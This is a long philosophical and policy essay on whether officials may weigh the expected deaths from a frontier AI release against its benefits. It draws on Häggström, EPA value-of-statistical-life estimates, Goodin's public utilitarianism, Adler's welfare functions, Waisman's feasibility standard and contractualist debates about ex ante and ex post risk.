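# Whether Public Officials May Weigh Expected Deaths Against Benefits When Regulating AI

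## The question and the terms it uses

An official who regulates artificial intelligence (AI) may have to decide whether to permit, delay or forbid a new model that has a small chance of killing a great many people and a good chance of speeding up medical research. Permitting the model exposes everyone to the danger. Delaying it leaves sick people waiting for treatments it might help find, and forbidding it may mean they never get them. One way to choose is to estimate the deaths each option would cause or prevent, weight them by how likely they are, and compare the totals, perhaps counting economic and other benefits as well. Philosophers, economists and courts disagree about whether a public official may decide this way, and about whether the company that built the model may.

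Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a developer is a company that builds and releases them. Governments already have some power over these releases. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office prepared to use its enforcement powers from 2 August 2026, though the Commission describes technical dialogue with developers as its first choice.

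The American arrangements are looser. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a 30-day review of powerful models before launch. The review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block anything, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials intervened anyway. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reported that an export-control order had led the developer Anthropic to pull its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and that the White House had then asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a few approved partners. The Commerce Department had lifted the limits on Anthropic by 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions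 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026) was describing a de facto licensing system under a framework that the government had not published. These disputes were mostly about hacking rather than mass death, but restricting the models could cause harm, as could releasing them. OpenAI argued that keeping its model from the people who defend computer networks left critical infrastructure more exposed.

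### Expected deaths

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks whether a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone would be acceptable. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

Those 8,000 are expected deaths: the probability of each outcome times the deaths in it, added over all outcomes. A tunnelling job with a one-in-ten chance of killing 20 workers, and otherwise no danger, carries two expected deaths. Häggström's case works the same way:

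0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 + 0.999999 × 0 = 8,000

Häggström thinks this number deserves very serious weight in any decision to release such a model. He does not treat it as decisive, which is understandable given what the sum leaves out.

Among other things, it leaves out the benefits. Suppose, using invented figures, that the same model has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a drug that would save 200,000 people. In expectation, release would then prevent 20,000 deaths, 12,000 more than it would cause. Häggström declines to say how large the benefits would have to be to justify the risk.

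It also leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. Killing everyone alive would prevent all later generations from existing, and Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the Earth could hold 10 million billion future people. If that number replaces the present population, the one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, and the invented drug is negligible by comparison. Whether a count of deaths should include people who would never exist is disputed. Häggström has come to regard that dispute as an impractical detour, since the people alive now are reason enough to worry.

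The calculation covers one release of one model, but developers release many. A hundred releases at one in a million each carry a combined risk of about one in ten thousand, or just under 800,000 expected deaths. An official who judges each model separately could approve them all without considering that total. Häggström warns against setting an acceptable level of risk and then applying it separately to every new model from every company.

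Two further doubts concern the probability itself. The first is whether multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss is sound. Decision theorists have not settled when it is, and the reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. Häggström points out that with the largest estimates of the future population, a probability of one in 10³⁰ still yields trillions of expected deaths. If risks that small had to be avoided, nobody could cross a street. The second doubt is that one in a million is only an illustration, and no one has a reliable figure for a real model. An official without a figure may fall back on the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify regulation before the evidence is conclusive. A city applies this principle when it closes a bridge because an inspector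 has found an unexplained crack.

### Whose deaths, and whether they come together

Comparing 8,000 deaths with 20,000 involves aggregation, which means adding up the gains or losses of different people and letting the total decide. A lifeboat crew aggregates when it heads for five drowning strangers instead of one because five is more. Hardly anybody objects to that, but aggregation is more controversial when the losses differ in size. If headaches add up without limit, then some number of headaches outweighs a death, which many people find absurd. Limited aggregation is the view that many smaller claims may outweigh a larger one only if each is close enough to it in seriousness. On this view, a hundred people losing a limb might outweigh one death, but a billion people with headaches could not. Francis, who calls this partial aggregation, shows that it becomes hard to apply once the harms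 are uncertain. An official could treat a small risk of death as a trivial claim because the risk is small, or as a grave one because the harm is death.

A count of expected deaths also leaves out who the victims are. An identified life belongs to a known person, and a statistical life belongs to someone nobody can name in advance. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Norman Daniels contrasts Jessica McClure, the child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations, with the person who, based on traffic records, will be in a serious car crash tomorrow. People are more inclined to help those they can identify as being at high risk. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) trace this tendency through health, the environment and the law in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*. Whether it is a bias or a defensible priority remains open.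 *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* defends giving priority to people known to exist, arguing that only actual people can have complaints that others must answer.

It also matters whether a risk is judged ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by what then happens to them. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) uses a case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which the two approaches give different answers. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one buried mine, and one of them is certain to strike it. A villager with a detector can clear the mine but will catch pneumonia doing so, and the explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as the pneumonia would be for the villager. Ex ante, each labourer has a 1% chance of that injury, which is equivalent to a tenth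 of the harm of pneumonia, so no labourer has a complaint as strong as the villager's. Ex post, if the mine is not cleared, one labourer has an injury ten times as bad as the pneumonia would have been, and so has the stronger complaint. Aggregation gives the same answer as the ex post approach here, because a hundred complaints of one tenth each add up to ten times the villager's.

This case belongs to a debate within contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that some individual could reasonably reject on their own behalf. Because individuals can object only on their own behalf, the labourers cannot combine their complaints, so it matters a great deal whether we consider each complaint before or after the mine has gone off.

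AI catastrophe does not fit the field very well, because the field dealt with risks that were sure to hurt somebody. Extinction is a correlated risk, one that strikes everyone together or no one. Passengers on one aeroplane share such a risk, whereas drivers scattered across a country mostly do not. In Häggström's example, almost certainly nobody dies, but if anybody does, everybody does, so no outcome involves 8,000 deaths. The distinction between identified and statistical lives is also less clear, because we know in advance that the victims of extinction would be all of us, and only the event is in doubt.

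The number of expected deaths doesn't distinguish a certain, smaller loss from an unlikely catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, illustrate this with three environmental problems devised by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Each carries 200 expected deaths, yet Sunstein would address the third problem first, because losing some two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200 people. The standard theory of rational choice ranks options by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes, so a catastrophe counts only through its effect on that average, as Stefánsson explains in *Catastrophic Risk*. The theory can include Sunstein's argument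 only as a claim about how bad the outcome is.

Correlated risks can sometimes seem preferable. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and who know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. Schelling thought they should all take the same plane: each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves, and flying together nearly removes the chance that some will be left to mourn the others. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys that put people in the place of a planner and found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophe than for it. The surveys were hypothetical, though, and most concerned fewer than 1,000 people. Schelling's reasoning about bereavement also gives a strange result when applied to the whole human race, since extinction would leave no mourners and few people would count that in its favour.

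### What a small risk is worth in money

The calculations so far have compared deaths with deaths. Most regulation also involves costs, jobs and prices, so regulators usually use cost-benefit analysis, which compares all of a policy's gains and losses, including lives saved or lost, usually in money. For example, they need a common unit to assess a rule that raises car prices but reduces crashes. To express deaths in money, they use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one death on average.

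The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. In it, 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in the coming year, so removing the risk would prevent one death on average. If each person would pay $100 to remove it, the group would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. Dividing the $100 each person would pay by the 1/100,000 risk removed also gives $10 million.

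The $10 million in the example measures how people trade money against very small risks. It is not a price on anyone's life, and EPA stresses that it does not show what any person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual. The agency has proposed dropping the phrase "value of a statistical life" because it makes regulators sound as if they are asking people to choose between their money and their lives.

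EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) gives the figure EPA uses in practice as $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The figure comes from 26 estimates, published between 1974 and 1991, that range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. Most infer the value from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. EPA acknowledges that the studies are dated. It also warns that people may value a risk differently when it is involuntary, uncontrollable or catastrophic, and that the evidence is too limited to support a correction for most of these features.

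At EPA's figure, Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths count as a loss of $85.6 billion, or $10.70 for each of 8 billion people facing a one-in-a-million risk. An official who relied on this figure alone would approve the model if it promised to add $90 billion to the world's income. The figure should not be taken at face value, because the estimates behind it come from a few rich countries and measure risks that kill workers one at a time. A policy passes the cost-benefit test when its total benefits exceed its total costs, which EPA explains as meaning that the winners could in principle compensate the losers. That explanation does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Even in ordinary cases, the test ignores how gains and losses are distributed among people, so EPA treats it as one input among several.

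### Three questions and four positions

Arguments about AI and expected deaths often run together three questions that have separate answers.

One question is whether officials may add up lives at all. An official who compares 8,000 expected deaths from a model with 20,000 deaths prevented by a drug is weighing only lives against lives, but some people will still object that the 8,000 may not be sacrificed to save the 20,000.

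Another question is whether lives may be weighed against benefits that save nobody, such as income or convenience. Someone can accept the comparison with the drug but reject the one with the $90 billion. A believer in limited aggregation could reject it because the money, spread over 8 billion people, is about $11 each, and an $11 gain is too minor for any number of them to outweigh a death.

The remaining question is who may weigh expected deaths against benefits. A regulator acts for the public and a developer sells the product, so the same calculation may be proper for one and improper for the other. Häggström notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked almost none of the people at risk for their permission. A regulator's calculation can also affect a company's. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* recommends that agencies use the value of a statistical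 life to set penalties for safety violations where they want companies to have an efficient incentive to reduce the risk of death.

There are four main positions in the debate. The first is that officials should add up the expected deaths and benefits for everyone and choose the policy with the best total. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has defended this view as a philosophy for government. The second, held by contractualists, is that an official may impose a risk only if it is justifiable to each person who bears it, considered individually. The third, associated with the German Federal Constitutional Court, is that the state may not trade some people's lives for the lives of others, whatever the numbers. The fourth is that a private AI developer may have no right to weigh deaths against benefits in cases where a regulator could, because the company lacks a regulator's public standing.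 This view is compatible with any of the other three, which concern officials.

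## The case that officials should add up lives and benefits

Utilitarians hold that the right act or policy is the one that brings the greatest total benefit to everyone it affects. Many people consider this poor advice for private life. Someone who calculated the total benefit before visiting a sick friend would be a bad friend, and might take so long that they never visited. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin largely accepts this objection for private life but argues that it fails when governments use utilitarianism to make policy.

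Critics call utilitarians impersonal, because their theory gives no special place to friends, family or old loyalties. Goodin replies that this is a virtue in an official, since public servants must not play favourites. Critics also call utilitarians coldly calculating. Goodin accepts that kindness between friends ought to come from the heart, but he thinks an official who acts without working out the consequences is irresponsible. He cites the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought the worst thing about the British and French attack on Suez in 1956 was that the two governments went into it so unthinkingly. Critics also object that utilitarians judge acts only by their effects, so that nothing is wrong in itself. Goodin answers that governing sometimes means doing things that would be wrong for a private person, and that officials who stick to a list of commandments whatever happens are failing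 at their job.

This is an old view of what the theory is for. Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism, spent most of his effort on constitutions, legal codes and prisons. John Stuart Mill thought Bentham's philosophy could do little for the individual but could be used to organise "the merely business part of the social arrangements".

### What is special about public office

Goodin also has a positive argument, which starts from the fact that officials act mainly through general rules. A parent can decide what suits one child, but a transport ministry cannot set a separate speed limit for each driver. It has to ask which rule will work out best across a large population.

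Officials also know averages rather than individuals. They may know that a lower limit would prevent about 50 deaths a year without knowing whose, while private people usually know a lot about a few others. An official can add up expected effects using averages alone, but a theory that depends on what each person has done or deserves needs information that governments rarely have. For a similar reason, Goodin thinks officials should count people's basic interests instead of their pleasures or preferences. Tastes vary too much for a ministry to track, but basic interests are much the same for everyone in a society, and staying alive is presumably among the most widely shared.

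Officials can't avoid choosing, because leaving the speed limit unchanged also determines how many people die. Goodin remarks that refusing to think about evil outcomes is generally a good way to ensure that they, or something worse, happen. Goodin (1995), in *The state as a moral agent*, adds that people often have an excuse for not solving a shared problem, because no one can solve it alone. But that is also a reason for them to act together through the state, which is a moral agent too. An official who does nothing about a new AI model in effect leaves the decision to its developer.

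The last part of the argument is that an official's role carries a duty to serve the public at large. Goodin (1998), in *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility*, argues that public servants, like doctors and lawyers, take on duties with their jobs that other people don't have. Public servants' codes of ethics express the duty to serve the public mostly as a list of prohibitions. Four of the ten items in the American code for government service forbid officials to use their office for private profit, and two more are much the same. Goodin extends the duty to citizens when they vote, and so dislikes the question familiar from American presidential debates, "Are you better off than you were four years ago?", because it invites voters to think only of themselves.

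The argument about averages applies better to roads and air pollution than to frontier AI. Road deaths happen every day, so a ministry can estimate next year's from last year's. There is no record of AI catastrophes to average, so an official who adds up expected deaths from a new model relies much more on judgement than on statistics.

The philosopher Bernard Williams worried instead about who would do the adding. Under "Government House utilitarianism", named after the residence of a colonial governor, a small elite runs society by utilitarian calculation while the people it governs believe something else. The elite might have utilitarian reasons for secrecy if the public would be upset to learn how it decides.

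Goodin cheerfully adopts the name for his own view. He uses it to mean that utilitarian reasoning belongs in public office, which does not require secrecy. People can't follow a general rule they have never heard of, so officials who govern by rules have to publish them. The 1998 paper also gives voters the same duty as officials, so the doctrine is not only for those who govern. If there are things officials must never do, Goodin recommends external checks to stop them rather than relying on their consciences.

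Publishing a rule addresses the problem of secrecy better than the problem of expertise, because voters can read the rule but still can't check the estimates behind it. This is worse with frontier AI, where much of the information about a new model is available only to the company that built it.

### Whether sums ignore separate people

An official can be impartial without adding anything up. The philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished between a policy acceptable from a point of view that combines everyone's interests and one acceptable from each person's standpoint. Both count everyone equally, and Nagel preferred the second. Goodin therefore needs more than impartiality to show that officials should base decisions on the total.

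The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument against deciding by the total. A patient may reasonably accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person suffers and gains. When a government makes some people worse off so that others gain more, the people who lose are not the ones who gain. On this view, utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. Rawls held that each person has "an inviolability founded on justice", and found it incredible that citizens should have to accept worse prospects for their whole lives because others would gain more.

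In *Utilitarianism and Public Justification*, Freiman (2013) replies to Rawls and other public-reason liberals, who believe that governments may coerce people only on grounds that every reasonable citizen has reason to accept. Like Goodin, Freiman defends utilitarianism only as a theory of institutions. He first points out that the objection, as Rawls states it, would condemn every policy, because a dollar that goes to Al does not go to Bob. Rawls's own principle, which arranges institutions to benefit the worst-off class, requires everybody else to accept less than they could have had.

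To avoid this, Rawls's followers have to say which losses matter most, and they usually choose those of the worst off. Freiman asks whether that priority is absolute. If it is, a government should give each of the worst off an extra penny even when this costs everyone else billions of dollars, an implication Rawls recognised. Freiman thinks such a policy would hold everyone else hostage to one class, which also fails to respect them as separate people. If the priority is not absolute, large enough total gains to other people can justify a loss to the worst off, which the objection was supposed to rule out.

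Freiman also argues that public-reason liberals must add up costs and benefits across people on a large scale to justify policies that nearly everyone supports. For example, a government that builds a motorway can predict that some people will die on it, and much of the public benefit is shorter journeys. If no number of shorter journeys could outweigh a death, the speed limit would have to be close to walking pace. Contractualists can instead defend the motorway on the grounds that nearly everyone who risks dying on it also gets to use it.

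Freiman's dilemma is a serious problem for Rawls, but it doesn't address limited aggregation, which neither gives any class absolute priority nor allows unlimited adding. Freiman also restricts his paper to how governments should distribute goods, which is a rather different subject from the risk of death. His argument therefore supports adding up lives more strongly than it supports weighing lives against income.

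### Adding well-being instead of money

Economists routinely do this kind of addition, but they usually add up money. In textbook cost-benefit analysis, the analyst finds the change in income that would be as good or bad for each person as the policy, then adds up those amounts. The legal scholar Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, argues that this is a poor substitute for utilitarianism. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the policy with the largest benefit in dollars may not be the one that does people the most good.

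Adler would replace the money with a social welfare function, which is a rule for ranking lists of well-being numbers, one number for each person. The analyst first describes how each person's life might go under a policy, including how long it lasts and how much income the person has in each year. The next step is to convert each possible life into a number, *w*, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. The analyst then combines the numbers, weighting them by probability. Adler concentrates on two ways of doing this:

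Utilitarian value = the sum, over all people, of expected *w*

Prioritarian value = the sum, over all people, of expected *g*(*w*)

Here *g* is a function that rises ever more slowly as *w* increases, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If *g* is the logarithm, for example, raising one person's lifetime well-being from 10 to 20 counts as much as raising another's from 50 to 100. Adler favours the prioritarian version.

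The difference from cost-benefit analysis is easiest to see in the value of a statistical life, which in textbook analysis varies from person to person. Adler shows that, on standard assumptions, it works out as follows:

Value of a statistical life = (expected well-being the person would lose by dying now) ÷ (expected well-being the person would get from one more dollar)

Reducing a rich person's risk of death has a high dollar value partly because their future years contain somewhat more well-being, but mostly because a dollar matters less to them, so they will pay more for safety. In Adler's simulation, which uses American data, this dollar value is roughly 11 times as high for the richest fifth of people as for the poorest fifth at the same age. Measured in well-being, the benefit of the same risk reduction is only about twice as large.

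Two invented safety rules cost the same, and the same people pay for them. Rule A lowers the risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people aged 40 in the richest fifth, preventing one expected death. Rule B lowers it by 3 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people aged 40 in the poorest fifth, preventing three. The weights come from the simulation. In every row except the one in dollars, a score of 1 means the benefit of preventing one expected death among 60-year-olds in the poorest fifth. Scores are comparable only within a row.

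| Method | Rule A | Rule B | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook cost-benefit analysis | 25.3 | 6.6 | A |
| Cost-benefit analysis with one average value | $10 million | $30 million | B |
| Utilitarian sum | 3.7 | 6.0 | B |
| Prioritarian sum, moderate priority | 2.7 | 7.5 | B |
| Prioritarian sum, stronger priority | 2.1 | 10.5 | B |

The textbook method favours saving one rich person over three poor ones, by almost four to one. American agencies avoid this result by using a single average value of about $10 million for everyone, a practice Adler attributes partly to an ethical aversion to valuing people's safety by their income. The agencies' practice therefore agrees with Adler's method on this pair of rules.

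These methods give different results when the people saved differ in age. Suppose Rule C prevents three deaths among 60-year-olds and Rule D prevents two among 20-year-olds, all of them in the poorest fifth. With one average value for each death prevented, Rule C is worth $30 million and Rule D $20 million. The utilitarian sum favours Rule D by 5.6 to 3.0, because the young have more years to lose. The moderate prioritarian sum favours it by 10.6 to 3.0, because somebody who dies at 20 has also had much less life. Some people will object to favouring the young. Surveys that Adler cites find no public support for favouring the rich when saving lives, but less agreement that age should make no difference.

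At age 40, the utilitarian sum still gives a rich person's safety nearly twice the weight of a poor person's. Cancelling or reversing that difference requires the prioritarian function. Officials using the method would have to decide how strong the priority should be and defend that ethical choice.

Both of Adler's sums give two policies the same score if each person's prospects are the same under both, whether the deaths would come one by one or all at once. A one-in-a-million risk that AI causes human extinction therefore scores the same as 8 billion separate one-in-a-million risks of death, as long as one person's death does not affect how well other people's lives go. Anyone who shares Sunstein's view that a rare disaster is worse than the same number of scattered deaths will have to add that judgement separately.

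Adler's main analysis also assumes a fixed population, so it does not count people who would never exist. Goodin is likewise inclined to count only actual people, because counting all possible people would favour a population explosion. Neither calculation, as it stands, would raise Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths to 10 billion.

### People who bear the risk and gain nothing

In *At Risk with No Benefit*, Waisman (2026) attacks cost-benefit analysis of risks that fall on outsiders, who neither consume a product nor work to make it. His main example is 100,000 subsistence fishers who eat fish contaminated with lead from power plants. Each has a 1-in-50,000 risk of dying from it. A rule would halve that risk, preventing one expected death, at a cost of $12 million, or $120 for each of the plants' 100,000 customers. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, the rule fails the cost-benefit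 test by $2 million.

Waisman makes two objections to this result. The first is that the $10 million leaves out most of the harm. That figure comes from the $100 that each person would pay to avoid the risk, so he thinks it measures how bad it is to be exposed. On his view, the analyst has not counted the further loss when someone actually dies. Waisman traces this criticism to a 1978 article by the philosopher John Broome.

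The objection is not very convincing. People pay to avoid a risk of death because of what they would lose by dying, and Adler's formula divides that loss. One hundred-thousandth of the loss, added up over 100,000 people, is the full loss from one death. Adding the death again would count it twice, unless exposure to the risk is itself a harm, even to people who never notice the risk and never suffer from it. Waisman believes it is, but a utilitarian has little reason to agree.

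His other objection, about who gains and who loses, is harder to answer. If the fishers had to pay the $120 themselves, rejecting the rule would make sense, since it is worth only $100 to them. But they are not customers and would pay nothing. Rejecting the rule leaves them in more danger so that other people can have cheaper electricity, and cost-benefit analysis treats the two cases the same. Waisman allows that a large enough gain could justify imposing the risk, but he doubts that $2 million, spread over 200,000 people, is enough.

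A social welfare function only partly solves this problem. The prioritarian sum would give extra weight to the fishers if they were badly off, but no extra weight to a prosperous angler who faces the same danger and gets nothing from the plants. The sum depends on how well each person's life goes, not on whether the people at risk are also the people who benefit.

Someone who favours adding up could reply that people who lose from one rule will gain from others. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Waisman quotes, describes two people who each live near a factory that makes things for the other. Hansson accepts such exchanges only if everyone comes out ahead overall, which is difficult to check. The reply is weaker still for extinction, because there would be no later rules to make up for the loss.

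Waisman would replace cost-benefit analysis with a feasibility standard, under which regulators reduce a risk as far as they can without threatening the industry's survival or competitive stability. Some American environmental and workplace laws already call for this. In 2015 EPA adopted limits on wastewater from power plants. On one set of assumptions, the limits would cost $479.5 million a year, compared with a middle estimate of $463.0 million in benefits. The agency expected the average household to pay about $1.42 more a year for electricity.

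The argument for the standard is that the fishers also depend on electricity, even if it comes from other plants, so closing the whole industry would leave them worse off. As long as precautions don't go that far, the fishers have no reason to want fewer of them. Waisman thinks that people who get nothing from a firm can reasonably ask, in return for being put in danger, that the risk be reduced until any further reduction would be bad for them.

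However, the standard could require a profitable industry to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent one death when the same money could prevent many more elsewhere. Waisman also considers comparing individuals one at a time, which doesn't always favour regulation. A customer could object to paying $120 so that a fisher gets something worth $100. If a million customers shared the cost at $12 each, that objection would disappear, but the rule would still fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

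Waisman does not discuss AI, but people who get little from it are in much the same position as the fishers. At EPA's figure, a one-in-a-million risk costs each person $10.70, so someone who expects to gain $200 from frontier AI comes out well ahead, while someone who expects to gain $5 comes out behind even if other people gain $90 billion in income. Poor people can pay less to avoid a risk, so a regulator who went by what each person would pay would undervalue the danger to them. Waisman's example avoids this problem by assuming that everyone is equally wealthy.

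A developer could answer that people should look at AI as a whole, as the fishers should look at electricity as a whole. That argument would work if even people who never use a frontier model got better medicine or cheaper goods from the industry. Waisman finds it much harder to make for perfume or luxury goods, and it is not yet clear whether frontier AI is more like those goods or like electricity for a farmer who has no use for it. If the argument did work, the feasibility standard would apply, and developers would have to keep reducing the risk as long as the industry could afford to, even when a further reduction cost more than its value at EPA's figure.

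Waisman is more lenient towards activities that save lives directly. He thinks it at least arguable that a firm may impose a 1-in-100,000 risk of death on 100,000 people to make a vaccine that will save 1,000 others. The hypothetical model described earlier, which is expected to prevent 20,000 deaths and cause 8,000, might qualify for the same reason. But its ratio of lives saved to deaths caused is 2.5 to 1, compared with 1,000 to 1 for the vaccine, and it would most likely produce no drug.

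Regulators also cannot use the feasibility standard to decide whether a model should exist. Waisman assumes that the activity is permissible at some level of precaution, and asks how much more a firm must do. If a model stayed too dangerous after its developer had taken every precaution it could afford, that assumption would be false and the regulator would have to forbid the model.

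## The case that a risk must be justified to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the book that gave contractualism its best-known form, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a television technician, Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to rescue him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes while millions of people are watching. With enough viewers, their combined annoyance would outweigh Jones's pain, so an official who went by the total would leave him there. Scanlon thinks the broadcast has to stop however many people are watching.

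The viewers can't combine their complaints against Jones's, because contractualists let people object only on their own behalf. Rüger (2018) illustrates this in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with an example from C. S. Lewis. If two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity *x*, you may say the room contains 2*x* of pain, but nobody in it is suffering 2*x*. A contractualist therefore compares complaints one at a time and picks the policy that leaves the strongest complaint as weak as possible. On Scanlon's version, the number of people matters only when the strongest complaints on each side are equal.

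A complaint must also be about what happens to the person making it, so nobody can complain that a policy is bad for the world in general. Scanlon intends the theory to cover only what people owe to one another, and he accepts that other things matter too.

### Every large project kills someone

Jones is an identified person who is in pain now, whereas most regulation deals with unidentified people who may be hurt later. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses 10 million people who live under flight paths and never fly, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. On average, ten of them will be seriously injured. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody will be is less than one in 20,000.

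Someone who loses an arm this way has a much stronger complaint than a traveller who has to take the train. If that complaint counts in full, governments must ground every aircraft, and by the same reasoning they could not build bridges. The theory was meant to protect Jones from the football fans, but it now seems to forbid much ordinary public policy.

The trouble with ex post contractualism, the version Scanlon originally defended, is that if officials know a risk will harm somebody, that person has a full-strength complaint even if officials don't know who it will be.

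### Discounting a complaint by its probability

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, recommends the ex ante version instead. Under that version, someone living under a flight path can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk of injury. If governments banned flying, travellers would certainly lose its benefits. Flying is therefore permissible, because the travellers' loss would be greater than the burden of that risk.

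James distinguishes the "bad aggregation" typical of utilitarianism from a "good aggregation" that public life can't do without. He thinks an agency may follow a cost-benefit rule if each person could accept the principle that permits it. For that, the rule must generally improve people's prospects, and nobody may have a reasonable complaint about the risks it puts on them. James's official may do the same arithmetic as Goodin's, but only if each person could accept the method. James also thinks that whether to consider a risk depends on who is deciding. The chance of killing someone on a drive to the shops may be too small for the driver to consider, but a traffic regulator, who can see thousands of such drives, should take it into account.

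The philosopher Johann Frick gave the ex ante view its most discussed defence in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In his main example, which Rüger sets out in full, a virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralysed | 0 | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
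| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others | 1,000 | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 known children die | 1,000 | Certain death | Death |

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. An official who counts expected deaths has no reason to prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 3. On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is best, and there is probably no reason to prefer either of the other two. Frick thinks that treating Vaccines 2 and 3 as equal overlooks the thousand children whom officials would be condemning under Vaccine 3, knowing who they were.

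The argument for Vaccine 2 begins with one child. Rüger calls her Ann and supposes that full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Her prospects are:

Vaccine 1: 8

Vaccine 2: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. Every other child is in the same position as Ann, so a government that chose Vaccine 1 would give every child worse prospects. If it chooses Vaccine 2, it can tell each family, including those whose child dies, that it did what was best for that child given the information it had. Rüger rejects the argument but admits to finding it very seductive, and Scanlon has since changed his mind in its favour.

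The argument justifies too much unless something limits it. Suikkanen describes a rule that worried Scanlon, under which a government randomly selects a few people and subjects them to painful and dangerous medical experiments against their will. Before the draw, everyone can expect to gain from the rule, because medicine will improve and each person will probably not be selected. Frick's answer is the Decomposition Test, which requires every stage of a policy to be justifiable to each person at the time it is carried out. The draw may pass this test, but the experiments fail because the people selected then face certain harm. Vaccine 2 passes because nobody injects a child at any stage knowing that this particular child will die.

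Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, applies the test to a story, which its teller could not confirm, about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Only a quarter of the pilots were surviving their missions. Under a proposed plan, half the pilots, chosen by lot, would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, so that the other half could stay on the ground and live. The base rejected the plan. It would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival before the draw, but someone would then have had to send the losers to certain death.

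Under this test, approving a product may be fair to everyone at the time. But if a later study identifies the people the product will kill, and the regulator can withdraw it, leaving it on sale is a new decision that the regulator must justify to those people.

### Victims nobody can name

In Rüger's main objection, a villain holds 26 hostages, each in a glass box. One box is ordinary glass, and a bullet fired at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are reinforced, so bullets will only crack them, but the splinters will leave each occupant permanently disfigured, with a life worth 9.5 instead of 10. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box or at all the others. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her.

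Now suppose that the boxes are opaque. As far as anyone knows, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so each hostage's prospects are:

Shoot at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62

Shoot at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52

Frick's view now implies that the person in the ordinary box should die to spare the others some scars, although only what you can see has changed. Rüger thinks this is the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid, because the answer depends on how many hostages there are. With 20 hostages, the answer would be reversed.

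Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating. Saving the larger group gives each hostage a better chance of being in a safe box, and hostages are entitled to care about their own chances. That seems a fair answer to the charge of aggregation, but it does less to explain why someone should die because the glass has been painted over.

Frick might say that officials can justify their decisions only with the information they have. In a version of the vaccine case where an expensive test would identify which children would die, he thinks a government may skip the test, provided it has good reasons not to spend the money. Under that condition, officials at least may not skip a cheap test because they would rather not know the result.

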